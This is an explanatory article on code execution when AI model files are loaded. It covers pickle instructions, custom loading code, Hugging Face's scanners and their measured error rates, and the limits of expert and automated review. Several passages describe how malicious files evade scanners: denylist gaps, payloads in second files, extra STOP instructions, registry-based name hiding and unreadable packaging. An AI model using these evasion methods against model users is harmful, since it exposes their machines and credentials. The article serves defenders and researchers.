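# Judging whether code in an AI model file is safe: security expertise and the limits of automated detectors

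## How loading a model can run code

An AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for computing with them. Training produces the weights, and it is so expensive that most developers start from weights someone else has published. They download these from model hubs, which are websites where account holders upload models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*).

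A user downloads a model artefact, which consists of the weight files and any configuration, templates and code that come with them. A loader is a program or library function that turns the artefact into a usable model in memory. For many artefacts, the loader does little more than copy numbers from disk, but for others it carries out instructions that the model's publisher wrote. Those instructions run on the user's machine, with the user's access to files and the network.

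Those instructions nearly always serve only to rebuild the model, but occasionally they carry a payload, the part of a malicious artefact that does the harm. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists payloads that researchers have found on Hugging Face. Some collect details of the victim's system, some steal credentials, and some open a reverse shell, an outgoing connection that gives the attacker a command line on the victim's computer.

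### Pickle, a file format made of instructions

Most machine learning software runs in Python, and pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, uses it by default. An object can be a number, a list, or an instance of a programmer-defined class, and it can contain other objects. Simpler formats such as JSON handle only a fixed set of basic types by default. Pickle can save almost any object because a pickle file holds instructions for building the object, and loading the file executes them. Comments in Python's source code define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine".

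The machine has a stack, which is a pile of objects that instructions add to and take from, and a memo, which is a numbered store for objects to be reused. It executes each instruction once, in order, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack. Most instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gather several items into a list.

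The security problem comes from the minority of instructions that access the rest of Python. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these instructions into import, invoke and alter operations.

Importing means fetching an item from a Python module and putting it on the stack. The GLOBAL instruction is followed by the names of a module and an item inside it, and the machine loads the module if necessary. The item is usually a callable, meaning a function or class that the file can have run. A related instruction takes the two names from the stack, and others look the item up by number in a registry. By default, the machine will fetch any function or class that the file names.

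The REDUCE instruction invokes a callable by taking it and a bundle of arguments off the stack, running it with those arguments, and leaving the result in their place. It works the same way whether the callable builds an array or passes a line of text to the operating system as a command. Similar instructions create new instances of a class.

Some instructions alter an object that already exists. SETITEM stores a value under a key in a dictionary, APPEND adds an item to a list, and BUILD restores an object's internal state. If the object's class has its own method for restoring state, BUILD calls it, so an alteration can also run code. Ordinary models rely on all of this. The risk comes when the altered object belongs to the running Python session instead of the model, because the change can affect what happens next in that session.

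The pickle machine's limited instructions therefore offer little protection. A pickle cannot define a function, but it can call any function Python already has, and an attacker needs only one call to a powerful enough function. According to comments in Python's source code, the developers abandoned "any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe with Python 2.3, released in 2003, and removed the existing checks. Nobody had done a sufficient security analysis, and the developers saw no use that would justify the effort. The warning at the top of Python's *pickle* documentation now reads: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

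### A harmless example

A model's weights are stored in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. When a developer saves a tensor containing just 1.0 and 2.0, PyTorch writes a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive holds the raw numbers in a folder named `data/` and the pickle instructions in a separate file, `data.pkl`.

In PyTorch's *Source code for torch._tensor*, the tensor class has a method that pickle calls when saving a tensor. For an ordinary tensor, the method returns a function, `_rebuild_tensor_v2` from the module `torch._utils`, and the arguments it will need to rebuild the tensor on loading. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file.

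| Operation | What the machine does | On the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Fetches `_rebuild_tensor_v2` from `torch._utils` | The function |
| Ordinary data handling | Adds the arguments and bundles them together | The function and its arguments |
| Invoke | Calls the function with those arguments | A tensor containing 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Stop | Returns the top object | Nothing |

The arguments are routine. They include a reference to the stored numbers, the tensor's starting position, its shape, the step from one element to the next, and whether training should compute gradients for it. The last argument is an empty dictionary once meant for hooks, functions that developers attach to a tensor during training, which PyTorch no longer saves.

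Loading even a harmless file like this one imports a function and runs it. A rule that treated every import and call as an attack would reject ordinary PyTorch weights.

The example also shows how little of the relevant code is in the file. Python saves only the names of functions and classes, so what `_rebuild_tensor_v2` does depends on the copy of PyTorch on the user's machine. Predicting what loading will do therefore requires understanding the library as well as the file. Legitimate rebuilding functions can also do things that look suspicious out of context, such as opening named files on disk, which a program that steals passwords does too. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the format with a small invented library whose tensor class, on loading, calls a function that opens a named file and reads the weights from it.

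### Custom loading code

PyTorch's developers recommend saving only a model's "state dict", a list of tensors with their names, instead of the whole model object. The resulting file is much simpler, but it leaves out the rest of the model object.

A toy model in their documentation shows the gap. The model passes its input through a layer called `l0`, replaces any negative results with zero, and passes the results through a second layer, `l1`. Its state dict lists four tensors, a set of weights and a set of offsets for each layer. The step that replaces negative numbers has no weights, so the file does not record it. Someone with only the four tensors could not tell that the step exists, or even that `l0` comes before `l1`, except by guessing from the names. To use the file, a developer creates an empty model from a class written in Python, then fills in the numbers.

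For an established architecture, the class is in a widely used library, such as Hugging Face's transformers, and a short configuration file supplies the sizes. These libraries don't yet have a class for a new architecture, which may have an unusual attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates words to one another), a new way of encoding word order, or preprocessing specific to one scientific field. Siddiq and colleagues explain that the publisher then has to distribute the Python code with the weights, because otherwise every user would have to rewrite the architecture from a description.

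A model repository can include custom loading code, which consists of Python files that run when the model is loaded. In transformers, the user permits this by setting the flag `trust_remote_code=True`. The library then downloads and imports files with recognised names, such as those beginning with `modeling_`, and they run with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection of models, has a similar flag, `trust_repo`. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as their example. Its repository includes a Python configuration script that defines a class of settings, and loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True` executes that script.

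Custom loading code is easier to read than pickle instructions because it is normal source code. But there is far more of it, and it can do anything Python can, including define its own functions. It also takes work to find out which code matters. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from repositories with custom code across five hubs, then used static analysis (examining code without running it) to trace which files loading could reach. They found 67,009, a little over half. The rest were leftovers and auxiliary scripts. The flag makes no such distinction, so a user either accepts all of the repository's loading code or does without the model.

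Configuration files can also contain instructions that software acts on, as can chat templates, which arrange a conversation into the text that a language model receives.

### How common each route is

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues later examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle in 929 (9.3%).

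These two figures are not directly comparable because the samples and methods differed. The March 2025 sample included popular repositories of every age, including models older than SafeTensors, the best-known format without code, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. The later sample contained only repositories created within one year. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues checked the 1,266 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and found that 580 did not need pickle. Pickle may well be becoming less common among new models, but comparing these figures does not show how steep the decline is.

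Popular repositories also contain pickle files. The most popular pickle file in the newer sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. In the older sample, repositories that offered both pickle and SafeTensors versions had 1.7 billion monthly downloads. Users can still load a pickle file that a publisher keeps for compatibility.

Custom loading code is rarer. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The shares were 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other hubs. These percentages cover repositories of any popularity, so they are not comparable with the pickle figures either. They are also approximate, because the study counted any repository that had a particular tag or contained files with particular names, and a file's name does not prove that the model needs the file. Nearly two-thirds of the models with custom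 loading code on Hugging Face were for text generation. Monthly additions peaked at 4,898 repositories in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released new model families.

### Who or what can tell

Downloading only from reputable publishers reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. An attacker can copy a benign model, add a payload and upload the result as an improved version. An attacker can also take over a trusted publisher's account, or tamper with a copy of the model on a mirror or in a cache, so that users receive hostile code under the trusted publisher's name.

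The question is therefore who or what can judge whether code that runs on loading is benign. There are five main answers.

- A security specialist reads the code and compares what it does with what the model and its library should need.
- A scanner inspects the artefact before loading and labels it safe or suspicious, usually by checking the callables it names against a denylist (dangerous items, with everything else let through) or an allowlist (safe items, with everything else flagged).
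- A restricted loader does not try to recognise attacks and simply refuses to run any callable outside a permitted set, as PyTorch's loading function has done by default since version 2.6.
- A format without code stores the numbers and their labels and gives the loader nothing to execute.
- A program that analyses context follows how the code uses each callable, and with what arguments, and infers the purpose from that.

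Whichever of these makes the decision, it can flag or block a benign artefact (a false positive) or pass a malicious one (a false negative). When Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickle files, on 706 benign models, it wrongly flagged 177 (25.1%).

Suppose a scanner with about that rate of false alarms examines 959 benign and 92 malicious models, the numbers in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, and misses four of the malicious ones. The four misses are invented for the arithmetic.

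| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| Benign | 240 | 719 | 959 |
| Total | 328 | 723 | 1,051 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign artefacts that the scanner flags, here 240 of 959, or 25.0%. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious artefacts that it misses, 4 of 92, or 4.3%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 88 of 328, or 26.8%, so almost three out of four alerts are wrong.

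Precision also depends on the share of scanned models that are malicious. If the benchmark had twice as many benign models, the same scanner's precision would fall to 15.5%, even though both its error rates would stay the same. Precision would be lower still on a real hub, where malicious models make up a far smaller share than in the benchmark.

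## The case that a security specialist must read the code

A function's name shows what the function can do, but not why the publisher used it, and whether a particular use is an attack depends on that purpose. This is the main argument for leaving the judgement to a security specialist. Working out the purpose from the way the code uses the function takes knowledge of Python, the machine learning library and how attackers work.

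Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) came to this view in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* after building their own detector. They used dynamic analysis, loading 12,973 model files from Hugging Face in a contained environment and recording what the code did. They then searched the records for network connections, newly started programs, changed file permissions and text run as code. The search flagged 86 files. One author, with over two years' experience, read the records by hand, and a senior author, with over ten years' experience, checked the reading. They judged 14 of the files malicious.

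The other 72 files, which accounted for five in every six alerts, had opened a socket, which is an endpoint for network traffic. Each had tied the socket to the address a computer uses to talk to itself, then closed it at once, probably to test that networking worked. Nine of the malicious files had also opened a socket, but they connected it to an outside machine and gave that machine command-line access. Only the address and the next few steps distinguished the two groups' use of sockets. Casey and colleagues concluded that a detector has to reason about the purpose of a model's system calls as well as which calls it makes.

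### One function with two uses

Python's built-in function `getattr` is the best-documented example. It takes an object and a name, written as text, and returns whatever the object holds under that name. For example, calling it with a neural network layer and the text "forward" returns the layer's forward method, which computes the layer's output.

YOLO models, a popular family that locates objects in images, often need to call `getattr` when they load. A method belongs to a particular object, so Python cannot save it by module and name like an ordinary function. Python saves an instruction to call `getattr` on that object with the method's name. Qin and colleagues traced the call in a file from Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO versions. The call fetched the forward method of a Detect module, the part of the model that produces the final detections. Nothing that followed accessed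 the disk, the network or other programs.

A Python module is also an object, so if the first argument is a module that contains operating-system functions, an attacker can use `getattr` to get one that runs commands. The file imports and calls `getattr` in the same way whether the use is harmless or malicious. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to see the arguments and what the code does with the result.

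Benign uses of `getattr` are far more common than malicious ones. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, searched about 706,000 model repositories on Hugging Face and found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle files and another 456 in scripts for loading datasets. These made up 91% of the risky function uses in their search. They checked the arguments passed to `getattr` and found no malicious uses.

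*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) gives one reason why so many published model files use `getattr`. The transformers library automatically saves a file of training settings that uses it, so anyone who publishes the whole output folder of a training run may include `getattr` without having written it themselves.

A specialist's reading can settle such cases. Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe" in Qin and colleagues' sample of recent popular repositories. The researchers read the instructions in all 21 and found no malicious behaviour. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr` to rebuild themselves.

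### What a reviewer does

Several research teams have had to read model files by hand, usually to label a dataset. Their accounts differ in detail, but the work consists of five basic steps.

| Step | What the reviewer asks | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| List the callables | Which functions and classes will loading import or invoke? | Pickle instructions, Python's import system, how frameworks package files |
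| Trace the arguments | What does each call receive, and where does its result go? | Python internals, ways of disguising code |
| Read the library's source | Does this type of model need these calls? | The machine learning library, including older versions |
| Look for later stages | Does anything else load or run afterwards? | How the library behaves in use, known attack patterns |
| Compare with the stated purpose | Would a model of this kind read these files or contact this address? | Operating systems, networks, the model's field |

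The reviewer has to list the callables without loading the file. Python's built-in `pickletools` prints a pickle's instructions without executing them. Zhao and colleagues show the process on a model uploaded under the name `gpt2-elite`. They unpacked the archive, printed the instructions, and noticed an import of an obscure standard-library function that runs code. They then converted the instructions into equivalent Python source, which made the function's argument, an entire script, readable.

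With custom loading code, the first task is to find out which files loading will reach.

The length of the list depends on the library. Kellas and colleagues counted the callables in 252 benign models from 16 libraries. The 76 models for sentence_transformers, a library that turns text into vectors, imported five callables in total and invoked two. The 51 models for the current YOLO library imported 63 and invoked 11.

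A malicious file can also have a normal-looking list of imports. Ohayon and colleagues describe a file on Hugging Face whose imports matched those of a typical model from scikit-learn, a general machine learning library. The file ran an operating-system command when they loaded it.

Reading the library's source is probably the step that outsiders underestimate most. The reviewer finds the class that the file claims to contain, works out what objects it holds, and checks whether restoring them requires the calls on the list. Kellas and colleagues automated a version of this check, and the benign models that defeated their program show what a human reviewer has to know:

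- One model for PyAnnote, a speech library, used a class that the current version keeps only as an empty stub. A comment in the source explains that old models still need it.
- Some models carried records of their training, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), which the class definition does not mention.
- Some YOLO files included the library's name in the module path for certain layers and omitted it for others.

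Any of these could look like tampering to someone who did not know the library's history.

A reviewer also has to check what happens after the model loads. Two models for MeloTTS, a text-to-speech library, load a second pickle file when the user first runs them. Both models are benign, but three malicious models in the same study also used a further loading step to bring in their payloads. An attacker can also replace one of the model object's methods, so that the malicious code runs only when the user asks the model for an output.

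Comparing the code with its stated purpose is sometimes easy. Zhao and colleagues found a dataset loading script that closed the Chrome browser, collected the user's saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server, none of which is needed to load a dataset. Other cases, such as the 72 harmless sockets, depend on details like which address belongs to the local machine.

Few people are strong in all of these areas, and most people who download models are neither machine learning engineers nor malware analysts. Even a machine learning engineer who knows why YOLO saves a method may miss a disguised command, and a malware analyst who would spot the command may not know why the method is there.

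### The flair model

Kellas and colleagues describe one complete review. The model, `flair/ner-english-fast`, picks out names of people, places and organisations in English text, and has over a million downloads. Its documentation tells users to load it with a function from the flair library. That function switches off PyTorch's restricted loader, because flair models need callables that the loader doesn't permit. That leaves Hugging Face's scanner to protect the user, and it marked some of the file's imports as suspicious.

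The researchers read the operations in the pickle file, then read flair's source code to check that a model of this type should perform them. They decided that the model was benign. They write, "This task is costly for every user to perform for every model."

The case supports the specialist's claim, since the scanner had checked only the file and the evidence that settled the question was in the library. The cost of expert review is a real objection, but sharing reviews can reduce it. A million users could rely on one review if they trusted the reviewer and all loaded the same version of the file. That review would cover only the version the reviewer read, used with a compatible version of the library. A change to either could make another review necessary.

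### What no program can decide

Supporters of expert review can also cite a result from theoretical computer science. Fred Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can correctly identify every virus. He used "virus" in the strict sense of a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure D always correctly determines whether a program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program P that runs D on P and does the opposite of what D predicts.

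- If D answers "virus", P does nothing, so P is not a virus and D was wrong.
- If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs, so D was wrong again.

D therefore cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Cohen later published the result in a journal paper, *Computer Viruses* (1987).

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the point from viruses to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

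No program can detect password theft perfectly. For any program Q that steals nothing, someone could build a new program that runs Q and then sends the user's passwords to a stranger. The new program steals passwords if and only if Q finishes. A perfect detector could therefore determine whether any such Q finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review related results, including one for trigger-based behaviour, where a program does harm only when some condition holds.

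These proofs rule out only a detector that always answers and is never wrong. A detector can still do well on the files that people actually upload, most of which are nothing like Cohen's P. Good results on past files are no guarantee, however, once attackers start designing files around the detector. A detector can also decline to answer. A loader that refuses every file it cannot classify with certainty will never run an attack, but it will also reject some benign models. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, summarizes the general lesson as "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends redefining the problem to find practical solutions.

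Pickle is also easier to analyze than Python. It has no loops or conditions, so a reviewer or a program can go through a file's instructions from first to last. If every function the file calls is well understood, the whole effect of loading it may be quite predictable. The theoretical difficulty comes from functions that run arbitrary Python and from custom loading code.

The theorems also support the case for specialists less than they seem to, because nobody has shown that people can decide the cases that no program can. A specialist who meets sufficiently tangled code must either guess whether it is safe or refuse it, as a cautious loader must.

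### When the purpose is not in the code

Sometimes even knowing everything the code does is not enough to tell whether it is an attack. Suppose a model's loading code reads the computer's operating-system version and sends it to a server. This could be telemetry, the usage data that developers collect to find faults and plan updates, or it could be reconnaissance for a later attack.

Zhao and colleagues found a dataset script that sent system details, a list of running processes and the user's account name to an outside server. They classed it as reconnaissance, which is reasonable given the list of processes. But a legitimate telemetry function could send some of the same details with nearly identical code. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the publisher had told users, who controlled the server, and what that person did with the data. The repository may not contain any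 of this information.

Demonstrations by security researchers raise the same problem. Zhao and colleagues relied on manual review to separate proofs of concept, which show that an attack is possible, from real attacks. One account had uploaded ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings against downloading them, yet the models made working connections to outside servers. Casey and colleagues counted a file that only listed the contents of a folder and another that only printed a taunt among their 14 malicious files, though they suspected the uploaders were experimenting. A different team could reasonably have classified those two files differently.

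Unlike a program that examines only the file, a specialist can at least read the documentation, find out who owns the server or write to the publisher.

Often, though, the user can avoid the question of intent by asking whether the model needs the operation to load. Loading a model requires neither telemetry nor theft, so a user can refuse both without knowing which one the publisher intended. Ohayon and colleagues used this kind of test to label their 727 files, converting each pickle into readable Python and looking for operations that loading did not require.

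### Errors and scale

Expert labels are sometimes wrong. Kellas and colleagues tested their loader on 84 models labeled malicious, including two they built themselves and 82 from the studies by Casey and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. When Qin and colleagues reused the collection, they checked the labels and removed a file called `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin`, because reading its instructions and running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) both showed that it was benign. Kellas and colleagues had reported that their loader blocked all 84 models, so they had counted a false alarm on this file as a success.

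It is not clear who made the mistake. Both earlier studies describe manual review of what their tools flagged, so a specialist may have misread the file, but someone could also have introduced the error when collecting the files. The wrong label went unnoticed in one published evaluation, and it took another careful reading to find it.

These studies measure tools against labels that ultimately depend on people reading files, so the reading itself has no measured false-positive or false-negative rate. Casey and colleagues had a senior author check a junior author's work, which should catch slips but does not show how often two specialists working separately would disagree.

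Reading a sample is also a weak way to find rare attacks. Casey and colleagues read 383 randomly chosen models to check whether their detector had missed any attacks, and found nothing malicious. That result is still compatible, by a standard statistical calculation, with missed attacks in up to about 0.8% of files. Among nearly 13,000 files, that would be about 100 missed attacks, several times the 14 they found.

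Users add thousands of models a day to the more than two million already on Hugging Face, and Siddiq and colleagues call manual review impractical. How impractical it is depends on what the specialists have to read. This section assumes, for illustration, that one review takes an hour and that a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

| Material | Number | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Hugging Face repositories with custom loading code | 36,697 | About 20 for one year |
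| New repositories of this kind in the busiest month, April 2025 | 4,898 | About 33 for that month |
| Pickle files uploaded to Hugging Face over six months | 1.3 million | About 1,400 for those six months |

The repository counts come from Siddiq and colleagues and the pickle count from Ohayon and colleagues. A large repository may take far more than an hour to read, and a pickle that calls two familiar functions may take far less. Still, the estimate suggests that a large company could afford to have specialists read custom loading code, at least for the models it uses, though reading every pickle file individually is not feasible.

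Much of that reading would be repetitive, since thousands of files from one library may make the same few calls. Specialists can save effort by studying the library once and writing down what its models normally do. They can also let a tool choose which files they read, as Casey and colleagues did when they read the records of 86 files out of 12,973, but then they will not see an attack that the tool passes.

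## Scanners that look for dangerous function names

A specialist starts by listing the callables that loading the file will import. Most scanners compile the same list but judge the file only by the names on it. They don't check the arguments or read the library's source code, so they can scan a file in a fraction of a second without running it.

The two best-known tools of this kind are free and open source. Matthieu Maitre wrote PickleScan, and the security company Protect AI built ModelScan on the same idea. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan* page, the tool also covers H5 and SavedModel, which the TensorFlow and Keras frameworks use. Neither tool is designed to check custom loading code.

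### From file to label

A name-matching scanner works in four steps.

1. It finds the pickle instructions. For a PyTorch file, it has to open the ZIP archive and locate every pickle file inside.
2. It extracts the name of each imported callable by reading the instructions in order without executing them. Where an instruction takes the name from the stack, the scanner has to work back through earlier instructions to find the text.
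3. It compares each name with its lists. PickleScan has an allowlist and a denylist, and treats a name on neither as suspicious. ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist and grades its findings from low to critical.
4. It labels the file. One dangerous name is enough for a warning, however many harmless ones surround it.

Suppose a file imports three callables, and the scanner's lists cover two of them.

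| Callable | What it does | Which list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_rebuild_tensor_v2` | Rebuilds a tensor | Allowlist | Safe |
| A layer class from a little-known library | Builds part of the model | Neither | Suspicious |
| `eval` | Runs a piece of text as Python code | Denylist | Dangerous |

PickleScan labels a file that passes text to `eval` as dangerous, whatever the text is. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is titled *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* and shows the output for a demonstration model called `totally-harmless-model`. The output includes the file's location, the name `eval`, and a count of one infected file and one dangerous import, but not the code that `eval` would run.

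### Speed and reach

Matching function names works against careless attackers because the easiest attacks use a few well-known functions that run code or operating-system commands. Denylists have included these functions for years, and few models need them to rebuild their weights.

Scanning for function names is also fast. On a laptop, Qin and colleagues measured an average of 0.16 seconds per model for ModelScan and 0.21 seconds for PickleScan. Ohayon and colleagues got a similar time for PickleScan on a server, but 2.8 seconds for ModelScan. At PickleScan's laptop speed, one computer could check the 1.3 million pickle files uploaded to Hugging Face over six months in about three days, not counting download time. Even at 2.8 seconds per file, it would take only six weeks.

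A hub can therefore check everything it hosts. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company has scanned four million models on Hugging Face since the two became partners in October 2024. Scanning doesn't execute the file, so a hub can also do it before any user downloads the file.

### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face began with two scans, an antivirus check and a check of pickle imports. By July 2026, its site showed results from five sources.

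- PickleScan checks the imports in pickle files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page explains that the site lists the imports beside each file and highlights any that look suspicious.
- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for known malware in files of every kind. Cisco, which develops it, provides the scanning of every public file.
- Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other model formats.
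- A scanner from the software security company JFrog parses any code it finds in a model file and checks it for malicious use. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, JFrog designed it to reduce false positives.
- VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines, joined in October 2025. Its results link to a public report on the file, as VirusTotal (2025) announced.

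Promptfoo's *Open Sourcing ModelAudit*, which introduces a competing scanner, gives almost the same list as Hugging Face but has ModelScan in place of Guardian. Protect AI advertises Guardian as having newer scanners and supporting more formats, so error rates measured for ModelScan may not apply to the Protect AI results that users see on the site.

The five scanners are not equally likely to catch an attack. Hugging Face warns that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, and ClamAV flagged only three of 79 malicious pickle files when Ohayon and colleagues tested it. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of the malicious files, although the researchers only looked up existing records rather than submitting the files for a new scan. Both tools almost never flagged a benign file. Most of the protection against pickle attacks has to come from the specialised scanners.

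Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says that a scan starts at each commit, when someone saves a change to the repository. If any file is unsafe, visitors see a warning on the repository. If a file has no badge, its scan may not have started, may still be running, or may have failed.

For pickle files, the labels are "safe", "caution" and "unsafe". Of 8,859 labelled files in Qin and colleagues' sample of recent popular repositories, 66% were "safe", 34% were "caution" and 21 files were "unsafe".

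### Two tests

Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 252 benign and 84 malicious models, recording whether it raised an alert for each one. To find the benign models, they started from popular pickle models on Hugging Face, identified 16 libraries that load such models, and collected models for those libraries that were downloaded at least 100 times a month. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier studies, and the researchers built the other two to show that scanners could be fooled.

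Qin and colleagues reused nearly all of these models and added 715 others, for a total of 959 benign and 92 malicious models. They tested ModelScan and PickleScan.

| | ModelScan, Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan, Qin and colleagues | PickleScan, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign models | 252 | 959 | 959 |
| Malicious models | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| Share scanned successfully | Not reported | 79.3% | 98.3% |
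| False-positive rate | 6.3% | 4.9% | 28.7% |
| False-negative rate | 10.7% | 8.4% | 0% |

In the first test, ModelScan flagged 16 benign models and missed nine malicious ones. One sentence in the paper says the scanner raised no false alarms, but the results table lists 16. The nine misses probably include the two models that the researchers built to fool scanners.

The two tests agree fairly well on ModelScan, but they share many models, so the second is only a partial check on the first. Neither sample is typical of Hugging Face. Of the 706 benign models that Qin and colleagues added, 685 had no valid scan result from Hugging Face, and the other 21 were the files it had wrongly labelled "unsafe". They left out the thousands of files that Hugging Face had labelled "safe", which would presumably have produced fewer false alarms.

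PickleScan's false-positive rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. Ohayon and colleagues tested an older version on almost the same benign models as Kellas and colleagues, and it wrongly flagged 19 of 255, or 7.5%. Qin and colleagues' figures imply about 95 false alarms among the 253 benign models they took from that collection, or 38%. The newer version may have had a longer denylist, but the difference is probably mainly due to the counting rule. Ohayon and colleagues counted only files that PickleScan reported as infected, whereas Qin and colleagues seem to have counted any file with an unrecognised import. Users will therefore see far fewer false alarms if they ignore "suspicious" results.

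Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every benign file in both their own collection and the one from Kellas and colleagues, but two other teams measured false-positive rates of around 5%. Ohayon's team probably ran ModelScan or read its output differently.

### Files without a verdict

Qin and colleagues calculated error rates only for files that a scanner scanned successfully. This convention is reasonable, because a scanner that crashes on a file or finds nothing readable in it has not classified the file as safe or dangerous. These failures lower the scanner's coverage but do not affect its error rates.

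The convention can make a scanner look better than it would be in use. The full counts for ModelScan below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Flagged | Passed | Not scanned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 76 | 7 | 9 | 92 |
| Benign | 37 | 713 | 209 | 959 |

The published false-negative rate of 8.4% counts only the 83 malicious files that ModelScan scanned, of which it missed seven. Users must also decide what to do with the files it did not scan, and neither loading nor refusing them all achieves both of the low error rates in the published results. Someone who loads every file that gets no warning would load 16 of the 92 malicious models, or 17.4%. Someone who refuses every file without a clean result would avoid the nine unscanned malicious models but would also reject 246 of the 959 benign models, or 25.7%.

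PickleScan's false-negative rate of 0% has the same weakness. The benchmark includes seven malicious files packaged in ways that machine learning software can open but the scanners cannot. PickleScan read none of them, so none counted as a miss. If a user had loaded them anyway, at least 7.6% of the benchmark's malicious files would have gone undetected.

Unscanned files matter more than they would if scans failed at random, because an attacker can test a file against a free scanner before uploading it and choose packaging that makes the scan fail.

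Failed or missing scans are common among legitimate files too. In Qin and colleagues' sample of popular repositories, 685 pickle files (7.2% of the total) had no valid Hugging Face result. The most popular of these, from IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month. Users accustomed to loading such files without a badge have little reason to suspect a malicious file that lacks one.

People who run the scanners themselves can tell a failed scan from a clean one, because both programs finish with a different numeric code for each, which other software can read. ModelScan has another code for when it finds no file of a supported type. A company can set its download system to block any file that doesn't get a clean result, if it is willing to review the benign files this also blocks.

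### How attacks get through

Kellas and colleagues sorted ModelScan's nine misses into three groups. The largest group was five models that used harmful callables missing from the denylist. Python comes with a large standard library, and a machine learning user typically installs many more packages, any of which may contain a function that runs code for a legitimate purpose. A tool that measures a program's speed, for example, has to run the program. The scanner's developers have to find every such function in advance, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

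Three other models kept the payload out of the file that ModelScan examined. That file loads a second file, which contains the attack. The scanner finds only a call to a common data-loading function, such as one from the numerical library NumPy. It could scan the second file too, but that file may not be available at the time of the scan, and its publisher can change it later.

The ninth miss was a model with more than one STOP instruction. ModelScan stopped analyzing it at the first, before reaching the rest of the payload. An ordinary loader would also have stopped there, so the file was harmless by itself, but another malicious file could have loaded the rest.

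In other cases the loader reads more than the scanner does. Machine learning frameworks accept many archive and compression formats, load some damaged files, and sometimes try several ways of opening a file until one works. A scanner uses its own code to find the pickle instructions, and where that code is stricter or simpler than the framework's, the scanner can fail to read an attack. The seven unreadable files in Qin and colleagues' benchmark exploited this gap. Qin and colleagues avoid it in their own scanner by using the framework's loader to find the instructions, then intercepting them before anything dangerous runs.

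Even when a scanner reads every instruction, it can extract the wrong name. Pickle fetches some callables by number from a registry that may change while the file loads. Qin and colleagues built two test attacks that used this to conceal which function they would call. ModelScan scanned both files and passed them. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it did not recognise another import. It never identified the operating-system function that the files called.

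### Patches

Defenders of scanning reply that developers can fix each of these gaps once someone reports it. When PickleScan's developers learn of a harmful function that the tool misses, they create a sample file, write a failing test, and add the function to the denylist so that the test passes. They can also correct the code that reads files. In December 2025, SC Media reported three critical flaws that JFrog had found in PickleScan. Two involved malicious files that PickleScan misread or could not open, and the third let an attacker avoid the denylist. Version 0.0.31 fixed all three, and the tool has since reached version 1.0.4.

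There is some evidence that patching works. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, whose scanners had not flagged them. Ohayon and colleagues later tested five working attacks, including four files from that incident. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of the five. Both presumably missed the file with the normal-looking scikit-learn imports, since the researchers had chosen it for having passed Hugging Face's scanners.

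But patches arrive only after someone has found the gap, and they don't help people who have already downloaded a malicious model. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs wrote, in remarks quoted by CyberScoop, that lists of dangerous functions are "not scalable or adaptable as known threats morph". The only scans Hugging Face's documentation mentions are those run when a repository changes, so an old file might keep a "safe" label that a newer version of the scanner would not give it.

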